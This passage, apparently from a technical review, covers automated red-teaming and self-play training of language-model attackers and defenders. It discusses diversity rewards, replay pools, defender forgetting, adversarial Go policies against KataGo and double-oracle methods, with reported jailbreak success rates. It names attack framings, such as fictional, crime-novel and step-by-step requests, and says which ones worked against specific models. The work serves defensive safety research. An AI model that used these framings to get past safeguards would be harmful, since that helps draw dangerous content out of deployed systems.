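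Let $g_A$ and $g_D$ be the two roles' gradients and $\eta$ the size of an update. A step that improves the defender also changes how the attacker writes. This changes the attacker's expected reward by about $\eta\, g_A\cdot g_D$, in addition to the effect of facing a better defender. If this product is negative, teaching the model to refuse attacks also makes it worse at writing them. La Malfa and colleagues argue that the model then settles into self-consistency, where its attacks no longer seriously challenge its defense. Liu and colleagues saw a sign of this when their attacker sometimes refused to write harmful attacks. They describe these refusals as a safety feature, but the refusals also deprive the defender of training examples.

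La Malfa and colleagues' remedy, Anchored Bipolicy Self-Play (ABS), freezes the original model and gives each role its own adapter, a small set of added weights. An update to one adapter leaves the other unchanged. They tested each attacker on 100 harmful requests, against the other method's defender and against the original model:

| Model | Attacker | Success against the other method's defender | Success against the original model |
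|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Self-RedTeam | 6% | 18% |
| | ABS | 17% | 35% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Self-RedTeam | 6% | 9% |
| | ABS | 18% | 24% |

Results against the original model compare the attackers alone, while results against the other method's defender also depend on how strong that defender is. Against the original model, ABS's attackers were clearly stronger than Self-RedTeam's, but their attacks were not consistently more varied. Measured by sentence embeddings, ABS's attacks were more alike than Self-RedTeam's at the smaller size and less alike at the larger one.

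The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of sharing parameters, because Self-RedTeam retrained the whole model while ABS trained only adapters. A single adapter for both roles would have been a closer comparison. As a defense, ABS was much better on the 3B model, where it failed on 32.0% of DAN jailbreaks compared with 60.3% for Self-RedTeam. On a 14B model the results were mixed. ABS was slightly better on DAN but failed on 70.6% of WildJailbreak's harmful requests, compared with 66.1% for Self-RedTeam. The Self-RedTeam baseline may also have been weak, since its 7B defender failed on 72.6% of WildJailbreak in these tests, more than twice the 33.4% that Liu and colleagues report for theirs.

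Separating the attacker and defender roles doesn't guarantee a good attacker either. MAGIC uses a separate model for each, and its attacker still ended up weaker than an untrained one.

### Cycling

Training may also never settle. Rock-paper-scissors is the simplest example. Suppose an attack succeeds when the attacker's move beats the defender's, and the two sides take turns switching to the best reply to the other's latest move. The defender starts with rock.

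| Update | Attacker's move | Defender's move | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Attacker trains | Paper | Rock | Succeeds |
| 2. Defender trains | Paper | Scissors | Fails |
| 3. Attacker trains | Rock | Scissors | Succeeds |
| 4. Defender trains | Rock | Paper | Fails |
| 5. Attacker trains | Scissors | Paper | Succeeds |
| 6. Defender trains | Scissors | Rock | Fails |

After six updates, the defender is playing rock again. A developer who measured the attacker's success rate after each defender update would have recorded 0% three times, although every version of the defender always loses to one of the three moves. At equilibrium, the defender chooses each move with probability one third, which holds any attacker to a success rate of one third. The defender's moves average out to this mixture over a full cycle, but no single version plays it.

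The game in Liu and colleagues' theorem doesn't have to cycle, because refusal works against every harmful prompt. Cycles can return when the defender is penalized for refusing harmless prompts. If the defender starts refusing more readily, an attacker can exploit this by sending harmless prompts that look harmful. When the defender learns to comply with those, disguised harmful requests may start to work again. A defender can also cycle because learning to resist a new attack makes it forget how to resist an old one.

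### Measuring what a defender forgets

Yu and colleagues define defender forgetting between an earlier training step $t_0$ and a later step $t$ as

$$F(t_0,t)=\mathbb{E}_{x\in\mathcal{H}_{t_0}}\big[\mathrm{ASR}_t(x)-\mathrm{ASR}_{t_0}(x)\big].$$

$\mathcal{H}_{t_0}$ is the set of attacks that the attacker wrote at step $t_0$ and that succeeded against the defender at that step. $\mathrm{ASR}_t(x)$ is the probability that attack $x$ succeeds against the defender at step $t$. The defender has forgotten if $F$ exceeds a chosen positive tolerance.

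This definition can miss forgetting. Suppose 100 attacks succeed every time at step $t_0$. Training cuts the number that work to 5, but it later rises to 40. The defender has clearly forgotten something, but $F$ is $0.40-1.00=-0.60$. If the defender's replies don't vary, $F$ can never be positive, because every attack in the set starts with a success rate of 100%. Measuring from the point when only 5 attacks worked gives $0.40-0.05=0.35$, a positive value that reflects the forgetting.

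Their experiment is more informative than the formula. They took 4,000 attacks from around each of three training steps and replayed them against the final defender from the same run. One run also trained the defender on stored attacks from earlier rounds:

| Attacks from around | Success without stored attacks in training | Success with stored attacks in training |
|---|---|---|
| Step 100 | 24.5% | 7.3% |
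| Step 200 | 20.1% | 7.8% |
| Step 300 | 12.8% | 8.1% |

In the run without stored attacks, the oldest attacks worked about twice as often as the newest. This is consistent with forgetting, but the defender may never have fully learned to resist the oldest attacks. Testing them again soon after step 100 would have shown which explanation was right. Each configuration also ran only once, and the two runs produced different attacks.

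### Go programs that beat professionals and lose to weak players

The board game Go has a longer record of attack and defense, and each game has an objective winner. KataGo, a leading open-source Go program, learned by playing against itself and plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an attacker against a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacker could query KataGo's network to predict its moves but couldn't see its weights.

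The first attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It was trained with 0.13% of the compute used for KataGo and won 99.9% of games against a version that chose moves without searching ahead. The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result, and trained the attacker again. This time it found a completely different exploit, luring KataGo into forming a large ring of stones that KataGo failed to protect from capture. This cyclic attack (named after the ring, not the cycling of strategies) won 95.7% of games against the patched program even when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move. It still won 72% against an unpatched version that examined ten million positions per move.

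The attacker beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but the attacker is a poor Go player that amateurs can beat. The relationship is circular, as in rock-paper-scissors. Some researchers had expected such cycles to become rare at high levels of skill. Self-play had not protected KataGo, probably because an opponent that plays like KataGo almost never attacks this way.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defenses. In one, KataGo's developer started at most a few tenths of a percent of its practice games from positions that exposed the weakness. In another, the researchers alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo for nine rounds. In the third, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, in case the convolutional design caused the weakness. They then trained new attackers against each defended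 program. KataGo plays better when it searches more positions per move, and its December 2023 version is already superhuman at 64.

| Defense | New attacker | Positions searched per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice positions, December 2023 | Gift attack | 512 | 91% |
| | Cyclic attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| | The same cyclic attack | 65,536 | 27% |
| Practice positions, May 2024 | Cyclic attack with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
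| Nine rounds of training | Attacker from the ninth round | 65,536 | 42% |
| | Attacker trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| | The same separate attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Adapted version of the original attacker | 65,536 | 78% |

The 27% figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, an account of the work by the research institute FAR.AI. In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly lets the attacker capture two stones and then can't recapture because the rules forbid repeating a position. The developer added positions from this attack and the newer cyclic attack to KataGo's training games, but the May 2024 version still lost more than half its games to another cyclic attack.

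The defenses made attacks harder. The separately trained attacker almost never won once the program searched 4,096 positions, and the original attacker never beat the December 2023 version. But the defended programs had learned to resist particular attacks much better than to protect rings of stones in general. KataGo's developer, commenting on *Beyond the Board*, pointed out that the vision transformer attack and the separately trained attacker's attack were both still cyclic. Human players can easily learn to defend against all these variants.

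The nine-round experiment shows that a defense can fail to generalize without forgetting its training. With at least a modest amount of search, each version of the program usually beat every attacker from earlier rounds, which Tseng and colleagues attribute to a training window long enough to include games from all of them. The final program was still vulnerable to an attacker trained with less than 5% as much compute as the program itself.

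The programs from rounds 5, 6 and 8 also looked safer than they were, because they lost relatively few games to the attackers trained against them. The ninth-round attacker beat them all, even when they used a lot of search. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the earlier attackers had become stuck during training and that these programs were no more robust than the final one. A developer who stopped after one of those rounds would have wrongly concluded that the defense was strong.

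A Go player has no equivalent of a language model's refusal. In other ways, Go should be an easier case than language-model safety, because the rules limit each move and one side's loss is always the other's gain. During the nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much compute as training the defenders, so a more efficient search for attacks might have exposed the program to many more of them.

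### Keeping old opponents

The standard remedy for forgetting is to keep old opponents in training. In the 1990s, Christopher Rosin and Richard Belew proposed a "hall of fame" for evolutionary algorithms that learn to play games. It stores the best player from each generation, and new players compete against a sample of these as well as their current rivals. In the rock-paper-scissors example, a defender that faced all three earlier attackers equally often could no longer gain by switching to any one move. A defender that has to commit to one move still loses to one of the attackers, so keeping old opponents doesn't by itself create a mixed strategy.

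Storing individual attacks is cheaper than storing attackers. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Be Your Own Red Teamer*, do this in Safety Self-Play, in which one language model again plays both roles. A judge scores each reply, and the defender's reward runs from 0 for a complete safety failure to 1 for a safe reply. If the reward falls below a threshold, the attack goes into a pool for later training. A second pool stores requests for which the attacker failed to write a working attack. The system replays the items with the highest values of

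$$(1-\bar r_i)+c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n_i+1}},$$

where $\bar r_i$ is the latest reward on item $i$, $n_i$ is the number of times the system has replayed it, $N$ is the number of items in the pool, and $c$ is a constant. The first term favors items that still cause failures, and the second favors items that the system has rarely tried. With $N=1{,}000$ and $c=0.5$, an attack with a reward of 0.25 and nine replays scores 1.17. One with a reward of 0.5 and no replays scores 1.81, so it goes first although the defender handles it better.

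Replay seems to help. On Qwen2.5-7B, six outside attacks succeeded an average of 2.0% of the time against the full method and 5.1% without replay. With replay but no selection rule, the average was 4.2%, so most of the benefit depended on choosing the right items to replay. However, these tests measure general robustness, so they don't establish whether the defender remembered attacks from earlier in training.

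In the same experiment, the average success rate rose to 6.2% when the attacker and defender did not share a model, the opposite of what La Malfa and colleagues' argument would predict. Parameter sharing may therefore help in some setups and hurt in others. The attacker also scored about as high on diversity as one trained with a diversity reward. The researchers conclude that co-training alone is enough to produce varied attacks, but they measured diversity with Self-BLEU, which captures only differences in wording.

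The pool is also a weak defense against forgetting, because the system deletes a stored attack once the defender's reward on it reaches the threshold. If the defender later becomes vulnerable to that attack again, the problem won't be detected unless the attacker happens to rediscover it. If replies vary, one lucky refusal can also remove an attack that usually works. Keeping a random sample of the deleted attacks and retesting them periodically would catch both problems with little extra computation.

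## Rewarding attackers for diversity

Replaying stored attacks can keep a defender from forgetting them, but the store contains only what the attacker has already written. A diversity reward is meant to make the attacker write something else. It pays the attacker for differing from its other or earlier attacks, so that an attack $x$ earns

$$R_{\text{total}}(x)=R(x)+\lambda D(x).$$

Here $R$ is the usual reward for success, $D$ measures how different the attack is, and $\lambda$ sets the weight given to that difference. The methods differ mostly in how they define $D$. Training tends to find the easiest way to increase $D$, so an attacker rewarded for new wording may simply rephrase the same attack.

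### Uncertainty about the next token

An entropy bonus pays the attacker for being unpredictable. If the KL penalty has weight $\beta$ and the bonus has weight $\lambda$, the best possible policy is

$$\pi^*(x)\propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)^{\beta/(\beta+\lambda)}\,e^{R(x)/(\beta+\lambda)}.$$

With $\lambda=0$, this is the earlier result for the KL penalty alone. With $\lambda=\beta$, the probability ratio between two equally successful texts becomes the square root of their ratio under the starting model. If the starting model writes one text 10,000 times less often than the other, the rarer text ends up only 100 times less common. The KL penalty alone would leave the ratio at 10,000. But the bonus makes all rare texts more likely, most of which are nonsense.

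Bullwinkel and colleagues tried two ways of controlling entropy in AdvGRPO, their co-training method. Their attackers were already strong. A judge scored each of the defender's replies from 0 to 10 for relevance to the harmful goal ($a$), harmful content ($c$) and detail ($d$), and the attacker earned $a(c+d)/200$. It earned a further reward for prompts that were coherent and stayed faithful to the goal. After training against GPT-4.1, the attackers succeeded on these shares of HarmBench's standard requests:

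| Attacker | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, one turn | 29.0% | 69.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, several turns | 37.0% | 84.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, one turn | 33.0% | 79.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, several turns | 60.0% | 91.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B with reasoning, one turn | 0.5% | 71.0% |

The 14B multi-turn attacker also succeeded on 82% to 93% of requests against three models it had never trained on. Models with their safety training removed but no attack training reached at most 55.0% against GPT-4.1, so willingness to write attacks was not enough.

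The attackers were not rewarded for variety, and they converged on thrillers and crime novels. The reward formula may have encouraged this, since a detailed but harmless reply on the right topic can score up to half the maximum.

One of the two remedies was an entropy bonus adapted from *PISmith*. It applied only to the first five tokens, where an attack's framing usually becomes clear, and only when average token entropy fell below 2.0. Its weight increased when the attacker was doing badly. The other, on-policy entropy-flow optimization (OPEFO), pays no bonus. It estimates whether each token's update will raise or lower entropy, then rescales the updates so that the two effects cancel out. Bullwinkel and colleagues compared three 14B attackers after 200 training steps:

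| | No entropy control | Entropy bonus | OPEFO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | 1.02 | 1.60 | 1.17 |
| Attack success rate | 83.9% | 73.4% | 83.8% |
| Self-BLEU (lower means more varied wording) | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Mean embedding distance | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

OPEFO had little to correct and left the dominant framing in place. The bonus lowered the success rate by about ten percentage points and was hard to tune. When its maximum weight rose from 0.1 to 0.15, entropy exploded and the attacks became incoherent.

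The bonus did add some framings, including documentaries, screenplays and training courses. Bullwinkel and colleagues count these as superficial because each still places the harmful request inside a harmless fictional or professional scenario. That is a reasonable way to divide strategies, but a defender that refuses a request framed as a crime novel might still comply when it is framed as a training course. Training a defender on one framing and testing it on the other would have shown whether this happens.

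### Sampling in proportion to reward

Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the attack with the highest reward. A generative flow network (GFlowNet) instead tries to produce every attack with a probability proportional to its reward. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) applied this to red teaming in *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming and safety tuning*. A common loss for such training is

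$$\big(\log Z+\log\pi(x)-\log R(x)\big)^2,$$

where $Z$ is a learned estimate of the total reward over all texts. The loss is zero when $\pi(x)=R(x)/Z$. If two attacks earn 0.6 and 0.5, the attacker should write them 55% and 45% of the time.

The target is similar to that of ordinary training with a KL penalty, whose best policy is already proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)e^{R(x)/\beta}$. The loss is more useful in practice because it also works on stored attacks that the current attacker would almost never write. Training on a stored attack can raise its probability again if it has become too low.

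However, the loss can be zero on every attack in the training data even when that data is missing a whole family of attacks. If the attacker writes only attacks from family A, in the right proportions, and no attacks from family B are stored, the estimate $Z$ settles at the total reward of family A, and the mistake doesn't show up on any training example. This may explain why, as *Active Attacks* found, such attackers still settled on a single category of harm.

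*Active Attacks* changes the attacker's rewards by changing the defender. It periodically safety-tunes the defender on the attacks found so far. Those attacks then earn less reward, so the attacker has to look for different ones. This requires no measure of difference between attacks, and it works with both GFlowNets and ordinary reinforcement learning.

The main test was cross-attack success, in which one method's attacker faces a defender trained on another method's attacks. The reported gain over the best earlier methods was more than 400-fold. Since no success rate can exceed 100%, the lower rate must have been below 0.25%. Almost any improvement on a rate that low produces a large ratio, so the ratio is a poor measure of how often the attacks worked.

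### New wording and new meaning

The curiosity-driven method of Hong and colleagues keeps a record of earlier attacks and pays for novelty relative to it. In slightly simplified form, the attacker maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(x)-\lambda_E\log\pi(x)+\lambda_1B_{\text{word}}(x)+\lambda_2B_{\text{mean}}(x)\big]-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

The second term is an entropy bonus. $B_{\text{word}}$ is the negative of the attack's Self-BLEU overlap with earlier attacks, and $B_{\text{mean}}$ is the negative of its cosine similarity to them. Repeating an attack makes it less novel, so its reward falls even if the defender never changes. Hong and colleagues found more varied prompts that still worked, including some that drew toxic replies from a version of LLaMA 2 with extensive safety training.

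*TriPlay-RL* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses similar terms in a closed loop where an attacker, a defender and an evaluator train in turn. The evaluator judges the defender's replies, and the attacker receives a penalty for resembling its earlier successes. For a similarity of $s$, the penalty is essentially $e^{ks}-1$ with $k=\ln(11/6)$. It is 0.35 at a similarity of 0.5 and 0.83 at 1, so the penalty is disproportionately larger for near-copies.

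They then removed the penalty, the closed loop or both. Without the loop, only the attacker trained. The diversity score is one minus the average of the wording and meaning similarities:

| Attacker's training | Diversity | Success against Nemotron-Nano-8B | Success against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed loop and penalty | 0.588 | 85.4% | 6.6% |
| Closed loop only | 0.514 | 90.9% | 6.0% |
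| Penalty only | 0.156 | 95.1% | 2.8% |
| Neither | 0.004 | 98.2% | 0.2% |

The closed loop mattered far more than the penalty, even though the diversity score uses the same similarities that the penalty targets. The narrowest attacker did best against the weaker model but almost never beat the stronger one, so testing only on the weaker model would have favored the collapsed attacker.

Co-training did not prevent narrowing in the follow-up to Tava's experiment, but the defender there was weak. Tan and colleagues' defenders improved substantially. However, Tan and colleagues also updated the evaluator in their loop, so the benefit may not come from the defender alone.

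Another problem with similarity of meaning is that embedding distance depends much more on an attack's request than on its strategy. *CoFiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements from attacks on 50 harmful requests. Attacks with the same request and strategy had an average cosine similarity of 0.72. Changing only the strategy lowered it to 0.65, but changing only the request lowered it to 0.35.

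Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) had already tried to correct for this in *Diverse and effective red teaming with auto-generated rewards and multi-step reinforcement learning*. Their attacker makes several attempts at a given goal in sequence and gets more reward for attempts that succeed and differ from its earlier ones. Before comparing two attempts, the method removes the part of each embedding that describes the goal, so the attacker gets no reward for changing the subject, though a new character or setting may still count as different.

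### Paying for neglected strategies

DACE, Yu and colleagues' method, bases its reward on the grid of 120 strategy cells. The attacker names a cell for each attack, and the reward depends on how much the attack would even out an archive of earlier successes. If $H$ is the archive's entropy and $H_b$ is its entropy after adding one attack in cell $b$, the diversity reward is

$$D_b=\max\left(0,\ \frac{H_b-H}{\max_{b'}(H_{b'}-H)}\right),$$

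leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

Take a grid of four cells with 6, 2, 1 and 1 attacks in the archive. Its entropy is 1.089, and one more attack has these effects:

| Cell | Attacks already there | New entropy | Change | Diversity reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 1.034 | −0.055 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 1.121 | +0.032 | 0.40 |
| C or D | 1 each | 1.169 | +0.080 | 1 |

The division keeps the reward from shrinking as the archive grows. With ten times as many attacks in the same proportions, the largest possible change in entropy is only 0.012, but the rewards are still 0, 0.43 and 1.

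For a large archive, adding a small share $\epsilon$ of attacks to a cell with share $p_b$ changes the entropy by about $\epsilon(-\ln p_b-H)$. The reward is therefore approximately

$$D_b\approx\max\left(0,\ \frac{-\ln p_b-H}{-\ln p_{\min}-H}\right),$$

where $p_{\min}$ is the smallest cell's share. A cell earns something as long as its share is below $e^{-H}$, which is 34% in the example. At the entropy of 4.32 that Yu and colleagues report at the end of training, the cutoff is 1.3%, compared with an even share of 0.83%. The reward thus tolerates modest unevenness and stops paying only for clearly overused cells.

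Successful attacks get the full diversity reward and failed ones get half. The diversity reward gives the attacker something to learn from even when all its attacks on a request succeed, whereas plain GRPO would give them all zero weight. Since GRPO compares attacks on the same request, which mostly share a risk category, the reward probably favors neglected styles more than neglected subjects.

DACE covered 88% of the cells, while MAGIC covered 46%. The reward probably accounts for most of this difference, because the run that kept the grid but dropped the reward covered only about 35%.

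### DACE's replay pool

The same archive supplies old attacks for the defender's training. For each attack, it stores a count of successes $s$ and failures $f$. A new entry starts with $s=1$ and $f=0$, and the estimated probability that it still works is

$$\hat p=\frac{1+s}{2+s+f},$$

or 2/3 at the start. This is the mean of a Beta distribution, which also describes how uncertain the estimate is. To choose what to replay, DACE draws one random value from each attack's distribution and takes the 32 attacks with the highest draws. This procedure, Thompson sampling, favors attacks that usually work but sometimes picks one with little evidence either way. The defender trains on these together with 64 new attacks.

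The defender answers each replayed attack four times. If any answer is unsafe, $s$ increases by one. Otherwise, $f$ increases by one. Both counts also shrink by 10% each round, because results against earlier versions of the defender become less relevant.

DACE removes an attack from the pool once $\hat p$ is below 0.45 and the counts add up to more than 2. If we ignore the shrinkage, a new attack that fails one replay has $\hat p=2/4$ and stays in the pool, but a second failure lowers $\hat p$ to $2/5$ and removes it. This rule is safer than the one in Safety Self-Play, where a single good reply can remove an attack, but neither method retests deleted attacks.

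### Two levels of difference

A strategy label can hide repetition, as when every attack labeled "role play" uses the same character. CoFiBreak therefore pays for differences at two levels. A judge labels the strategies in each turn of a multi-turn attack. If $p_{i,k}$ is the share of strategy $k$ in attack $i$, and $\bar p_k$ is its average share among the effective attacks on the same request, the coarse reward is

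$$-\sum_k p_{i,k}\ln\bar p_k+\alpha\sum_k p_{i,k}\ln p_{i,k},\qquad \alpha=0.3.$$

Suppose the group uses one strategy 80% of the time and another 20%. An attack that uses only the common strategy earns a reward of 0.22, one that uses only the rare strategy earns 1.61, and an even mixture earns 0.71.

The fine reward compares attack embeddings after a linear transformation removes information about which request each attack serves. An attack earns one minus its similarity to the closest effective attack in its group, and a related term compares it with attacks from earlier training steps. The reward is meant to discourage the attacker from reusing a character, framing or output format.

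Song and colleagues trained the attacker against Llama 3.1 8B. On AdvBench, another set of harmful requests, it succeeded at least once in ten attempts on 98.8% of requests. SEMA, the most effective earlier attacker in their comparison, did so on 97.1%. The new attacker's diversity score was 0.363, about twice SEMA's 0.174.

That score measures roughly what the fine reward optimizes, so a separate check with a list of 397 strategies is more convincing. CoFiBreak produced 1.6 to 2.0 times as many distinct strategies as SEMA when the two were compared on equal numbers of successful attacks against three newer models. The strategies that worked also differed by model, with fictional framing most common against GPT-5-mini and requests for step-by-step instructions most common against Claude Opus 4.6. Testing with an attacker that relies on one strategy could therefore rank these models only by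 their resistance to that strategy.

Greater variety often helped the attacks transfer, but not always. Against Claude Opus 4.6, CoFiBreak succeeded within ten attempts on 71.0% of AdvBench requests and SEMA on 24.4%. Against GPT-5-mini, SEMA did better on the same requests, with 26.9% to CoFiBreak's 20.0%.

### When the reward for difference backfires

A diversity reward can also ruin an attacker. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to attack other models for any goal described in ordinary language, such as making the target produce malware. The best version raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 85% on goals used in training and from 20.9% to 29.4% on new ones. Its successful attacks were slightly less varied than those of the untrained model.

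Adding a diversity term sometimes improved both the variety of attacks and success on new goals. It also made training less stable, and some runs collapsed and produced very poor attackers. Researchers who report only the run that worked could easily make a diversity reward seem more reliable than it is.

Padmakumar and colleagues also added variety through the attacker's instructions. A larger model wrote many examples of each goal and many ways to disguise it, and each instruction combined some of these. The attacker tended to use the examples and disguises it was given. An attacker can't earn extra reward by only appearing to follow such instructions, as it might with a diversity term, but its range depends on what the larger model writes.

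One way a diversity term can do harm is by paying for attacks that don't work. Suppose a familiar attack succeeds 60% of the time and earns no diversity reward, while a novel one succeeds 10% of the time and earns the full amount. If success is worth 1 and novelty $\lambda$, the attacker prefers the novel attack under these conditions:

| Rule for the diversity reward | Expected reward of the novel attack | Novel attack preferred when |
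|---|---|---|
| Paid to every attack | $0.1+\lambda$ | $\lambda>0.5$ |
| Halved for failed attacks, as in DACE | $0.1+0.55\lambda$ | $\lambda>0.91$ |
| Paid only to successful attacks | $0.1+0.1\lambda$ | $\lambda>5$ |

CoFiBreak uses a rule close to the last one, rewarding diversity only above a threshold of effectiveness. When Song and colleagues lowered the threshold to zero, diversity rose from 0.259 to 0.321, but the success rate on the first attempt fell from 66.7% to 41.3%. These figures come from only 30 requests, but the drop is too large to dismiss as noise.

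The strict rule also has a drawback, because the attacker gets no reward for practicing an unfamiliar strategy until the strategy works. DACE's half reward encourages that practice but risks filling the batch with failures.

### Do varied attackers produce better defenders?

The usual argument for diversity rewards is that a defender trained on more varied attacks will also resist attackers it wasn't trained against. Most of these experiments can't test that. The main results of Hong and colleagues, Beutel and colleagues and CoFiBreak cover only the attacks, and Padmakumar and colleagues leave defensive training to future work. Tan and colleagues did train defenders, and their 14B model's failure rate on JailBreakBench, a public test, fell from 31.5% to 4.6%. But they compared versions with and without the diversity penalty only as attackers, so we can't tell how much the penalty contributed.

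Bullwinkel and colleagues' result is also indirect evidence for this. Their best co-trained defender failed on 21.2% of WildJailbreak's disguised harmful requests, compared with 8.5% for a defender trained with AdvGame, the rival method that also did better on DAN. Greater caution can't explain AdvGame's lead on WildJailbreak, because its defender also complied with more of the test's harmless look-alikes (94.4% against 88.8%). The co-trained attacker's narrow range of attacks may explain the gap, but the two methods differ in many other ways, and Bullwinkel and colleagues did not train a defender against a more varied version of their attacker.

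Replacing a 7B attacker with a 14B one lowered the defender's failure rate from 31.7% to 21.2% on WildJailbreak, but only from 25.7% to 24.0% on DAN. A stronger attacker that still uses few framings may therefore help against some outside attacks and do little against others. The evidence is suggestive at best, because each setting had only one run and the defender trained against the larger attacker also refused more harmless prompts.

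Lee and colleagues report that models tuned on their GFlowNet's attacks resisted other attackers trained by reinforcement learning. This is evidence for the claim, although attackers trained on similar rewards may share blind spots. The cross-attack test in *Active Attacks* also uses attackers from outside the defender's training. But a large gap between two methods in that test can come from a stronger attacker, a stronger defender or both, and the 400-fold ratio doesn't distinguish between these causes.

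The most direct evidence comes from DACE, where Yu and colleagues switched the diversity reward and the replay pool on and off while keeping the grid. These are the defender's failure rates on WildJailbreak's disguised requests:

| | No replay pool | Replay pool |
|---|---|---|
| No diversity reward | 19.3% | 15.0% |
| Diversity reward | 16.0% | 6.8% |

The diversity reward lowered the failure rate by 3.3 percentage points without the pool and by 8.2 with it. This makes sense if the defender forgets much of what it learns from varied attacks unless it sees them again. The ablated versions ran once each, but failure rates in three runs of the full method stayed between 6.2% and 7.6%, so the 8.2-point difference is probably not due to chance. More frequent refusals don't explain it either, since with the pool on, the defender complied with over 99% of harmless look-alikes both with and without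 the diversity reward.

Another run shows that varied attacks alone don't make a defender robust. When Yu and colleagues skipped the warm-up, in which the attacker imitates examples before reinforcement learning, its successful attacks still eventually covered 95% of the grid. But the resulting defender failed on 30.1% of the disguised requests, twice the rate of the defender whose attacker had covered only 35%. They attribute this to a weaker and more erratic attacker, especially early in training. If they are right, a developer can't use coverage to predict robustness without also checking how well the attacks work.

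Even the favorable comparison depends on Qwen3Guard, the classifier used in training, and DACE's defender looked much safer under it than under other judges. Yu and colleagues report results for the ablated defenders only under Qwen3Guard, so some of the 8.2 points may come from the defender getting better at avoiding what this classifier flags. DACE's lead over MAGIC against outside attackers can't be attributed to the diversity reward alone, because the two defenders also differ in the grid and the replay pool.

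## Training with populations of attackers and defenders

Population methods train a model against several opponents instead of one. They can broaden the range of attacks an attacker uses without rewarding it for variety, because the best attack against one defender often isn't the best against several.

Suppose four exploit families work against a model. A developer can train a defender to block any one of them, but that defender stays vulnerable to the other three. The table shows how often each family succeeds against each defender:

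| | Blocks A | Blocks B | Blocks C | Blocks D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family A | 0% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Family B | 50% | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| Family C | 40% | 40% | 0% | 40% |
| Family D | 30% | 30% | 30% | 0% |

If each side trains only against the other's latest version, the attacker alternates between attacks A and B while the defender learns to block one and forgets how to block the other. The attacker never uses attack C, although it would succeed 40% of the time against either version of the defender.

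Now suppose the attacker faces those two defenders equally often and can't tell them apart. On average, A succeeds 30% of the time, B 25% and C 40%. C has become the best choice, even though the reward still depends only on success.

### The double-oracle method

The example doesn't settle which defenders belong in the population or how often to use each. The double-oracle method, which McMahan and colleagues introduced in 2003, settles both for games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. It keeps a pool of strategies for each side and repeats three steps:

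1. Solve the small game in which each side may use only its own pool. The solution is an equilibrium, usually a mixture of strategies for each side.
2. Find each side's best response to the other side's mixture, searching all strategies and not just the pool.
3. Add any response that beats the current mixture. If neither side has one, stop.

The method starts with attack A and the defender that blocks it, and goes through five rounds. The last column gives in parentheses the new strategy's success rate against the opponent's current mixture.

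| Round | Attacker's mixture | Defender's mixture | Success rate | Strategy added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | Blocks A | 0% | Attack B (50%) |
| 2 | B | Blocks A | 50% | Defender that blocks B (0%) |
| 3 | 45% A, 55% B | 55% blocks A, 45% blocks B | 27.3% | Attack C (40%) |
| 4 | C | 50% blocks A, 50% blocks B | 40% | Defender that blocks C (0%) |
| 5 | 27% A, 32% B, 41% C | 46% blocks A, 35% blocks B, 19% blocks C | 32.4% | None |

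In round 3, the defender's mixture makes A and B succeed about equally often, since $0.45\times 60\%$ and $0.55\times 50\%$ both come to about 27%. C succeeds more often than either, so it joins the pool. In round 5, D would succeed only 30% of the time, less than the 32.4% the attacker already gets, so the method stops. Its solution is also an equilibrium of the full game with all four families.

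The attacker's final pool doesn't include D, even though D works nearly as often as the others. The equilibrium limits how often the best attack succeeds, but it doesn't include every attack that works. If the developer later finds a better defense against A, B and C, D will be the weak point, and nobody will have trained against it.

The 32.4% also assumes that the developer picks one of the three defenders at random for each attempt. The best single defender, the one that blocks A, would fail half the time against B. Random choice gives less protection when an attacker can retry, since three attempts with A would succeed at least once 69% of the time.

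In rock-paper-scissors, the method has to add every move before it can stop. *Self-Play PSRO* (2022) notes that the method stops early in many other games.

### Learning the best responses

Nobody can list every prompt an attacker might write, so the exact best response in step 2 can't be computed. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, replaced it with a policy trained by reinforcement learning. Their method, policy-space response oracles (PSRO), trains the new policy against opponents drawn from the current mixture. It then plays the policy against every opponent in the other pool to fill in the new entries of the payoff table, and solves for the next mixture.

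Several older methods are special cases that differ only in how they weight the opponents. Putting all the weight on the opponent's current version gives ordinary co-training, weighting all earlier versions equally gives fictitious play, and using equilibrium weights gives the double-oracle method. Lanctot and colleagues also gave every opponent a minimum probability, because a policy that trains only against the equilibrium mixture can't learn to handle anything outside it, such as family D.

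They first measured how badly ordinary co-training overfits. Pairs of players trained together at laser tag in a small virtual world, and the researchers then matched players from separate runs that differed only in their random seed. On the smallest map, pairs that had trained together earned 30.4 points on average and mixed pairs earned 20.0, a loss of 34.2%. A cheaper, parallel version of PSRO lost much less:

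| Map | Loss after ordinary co-training | Loss after parallel PSRO |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 34.2% | 5.5% |
| Middle | 62.5% | 8.2% |
| Largest | 71.7% | 15.0% |

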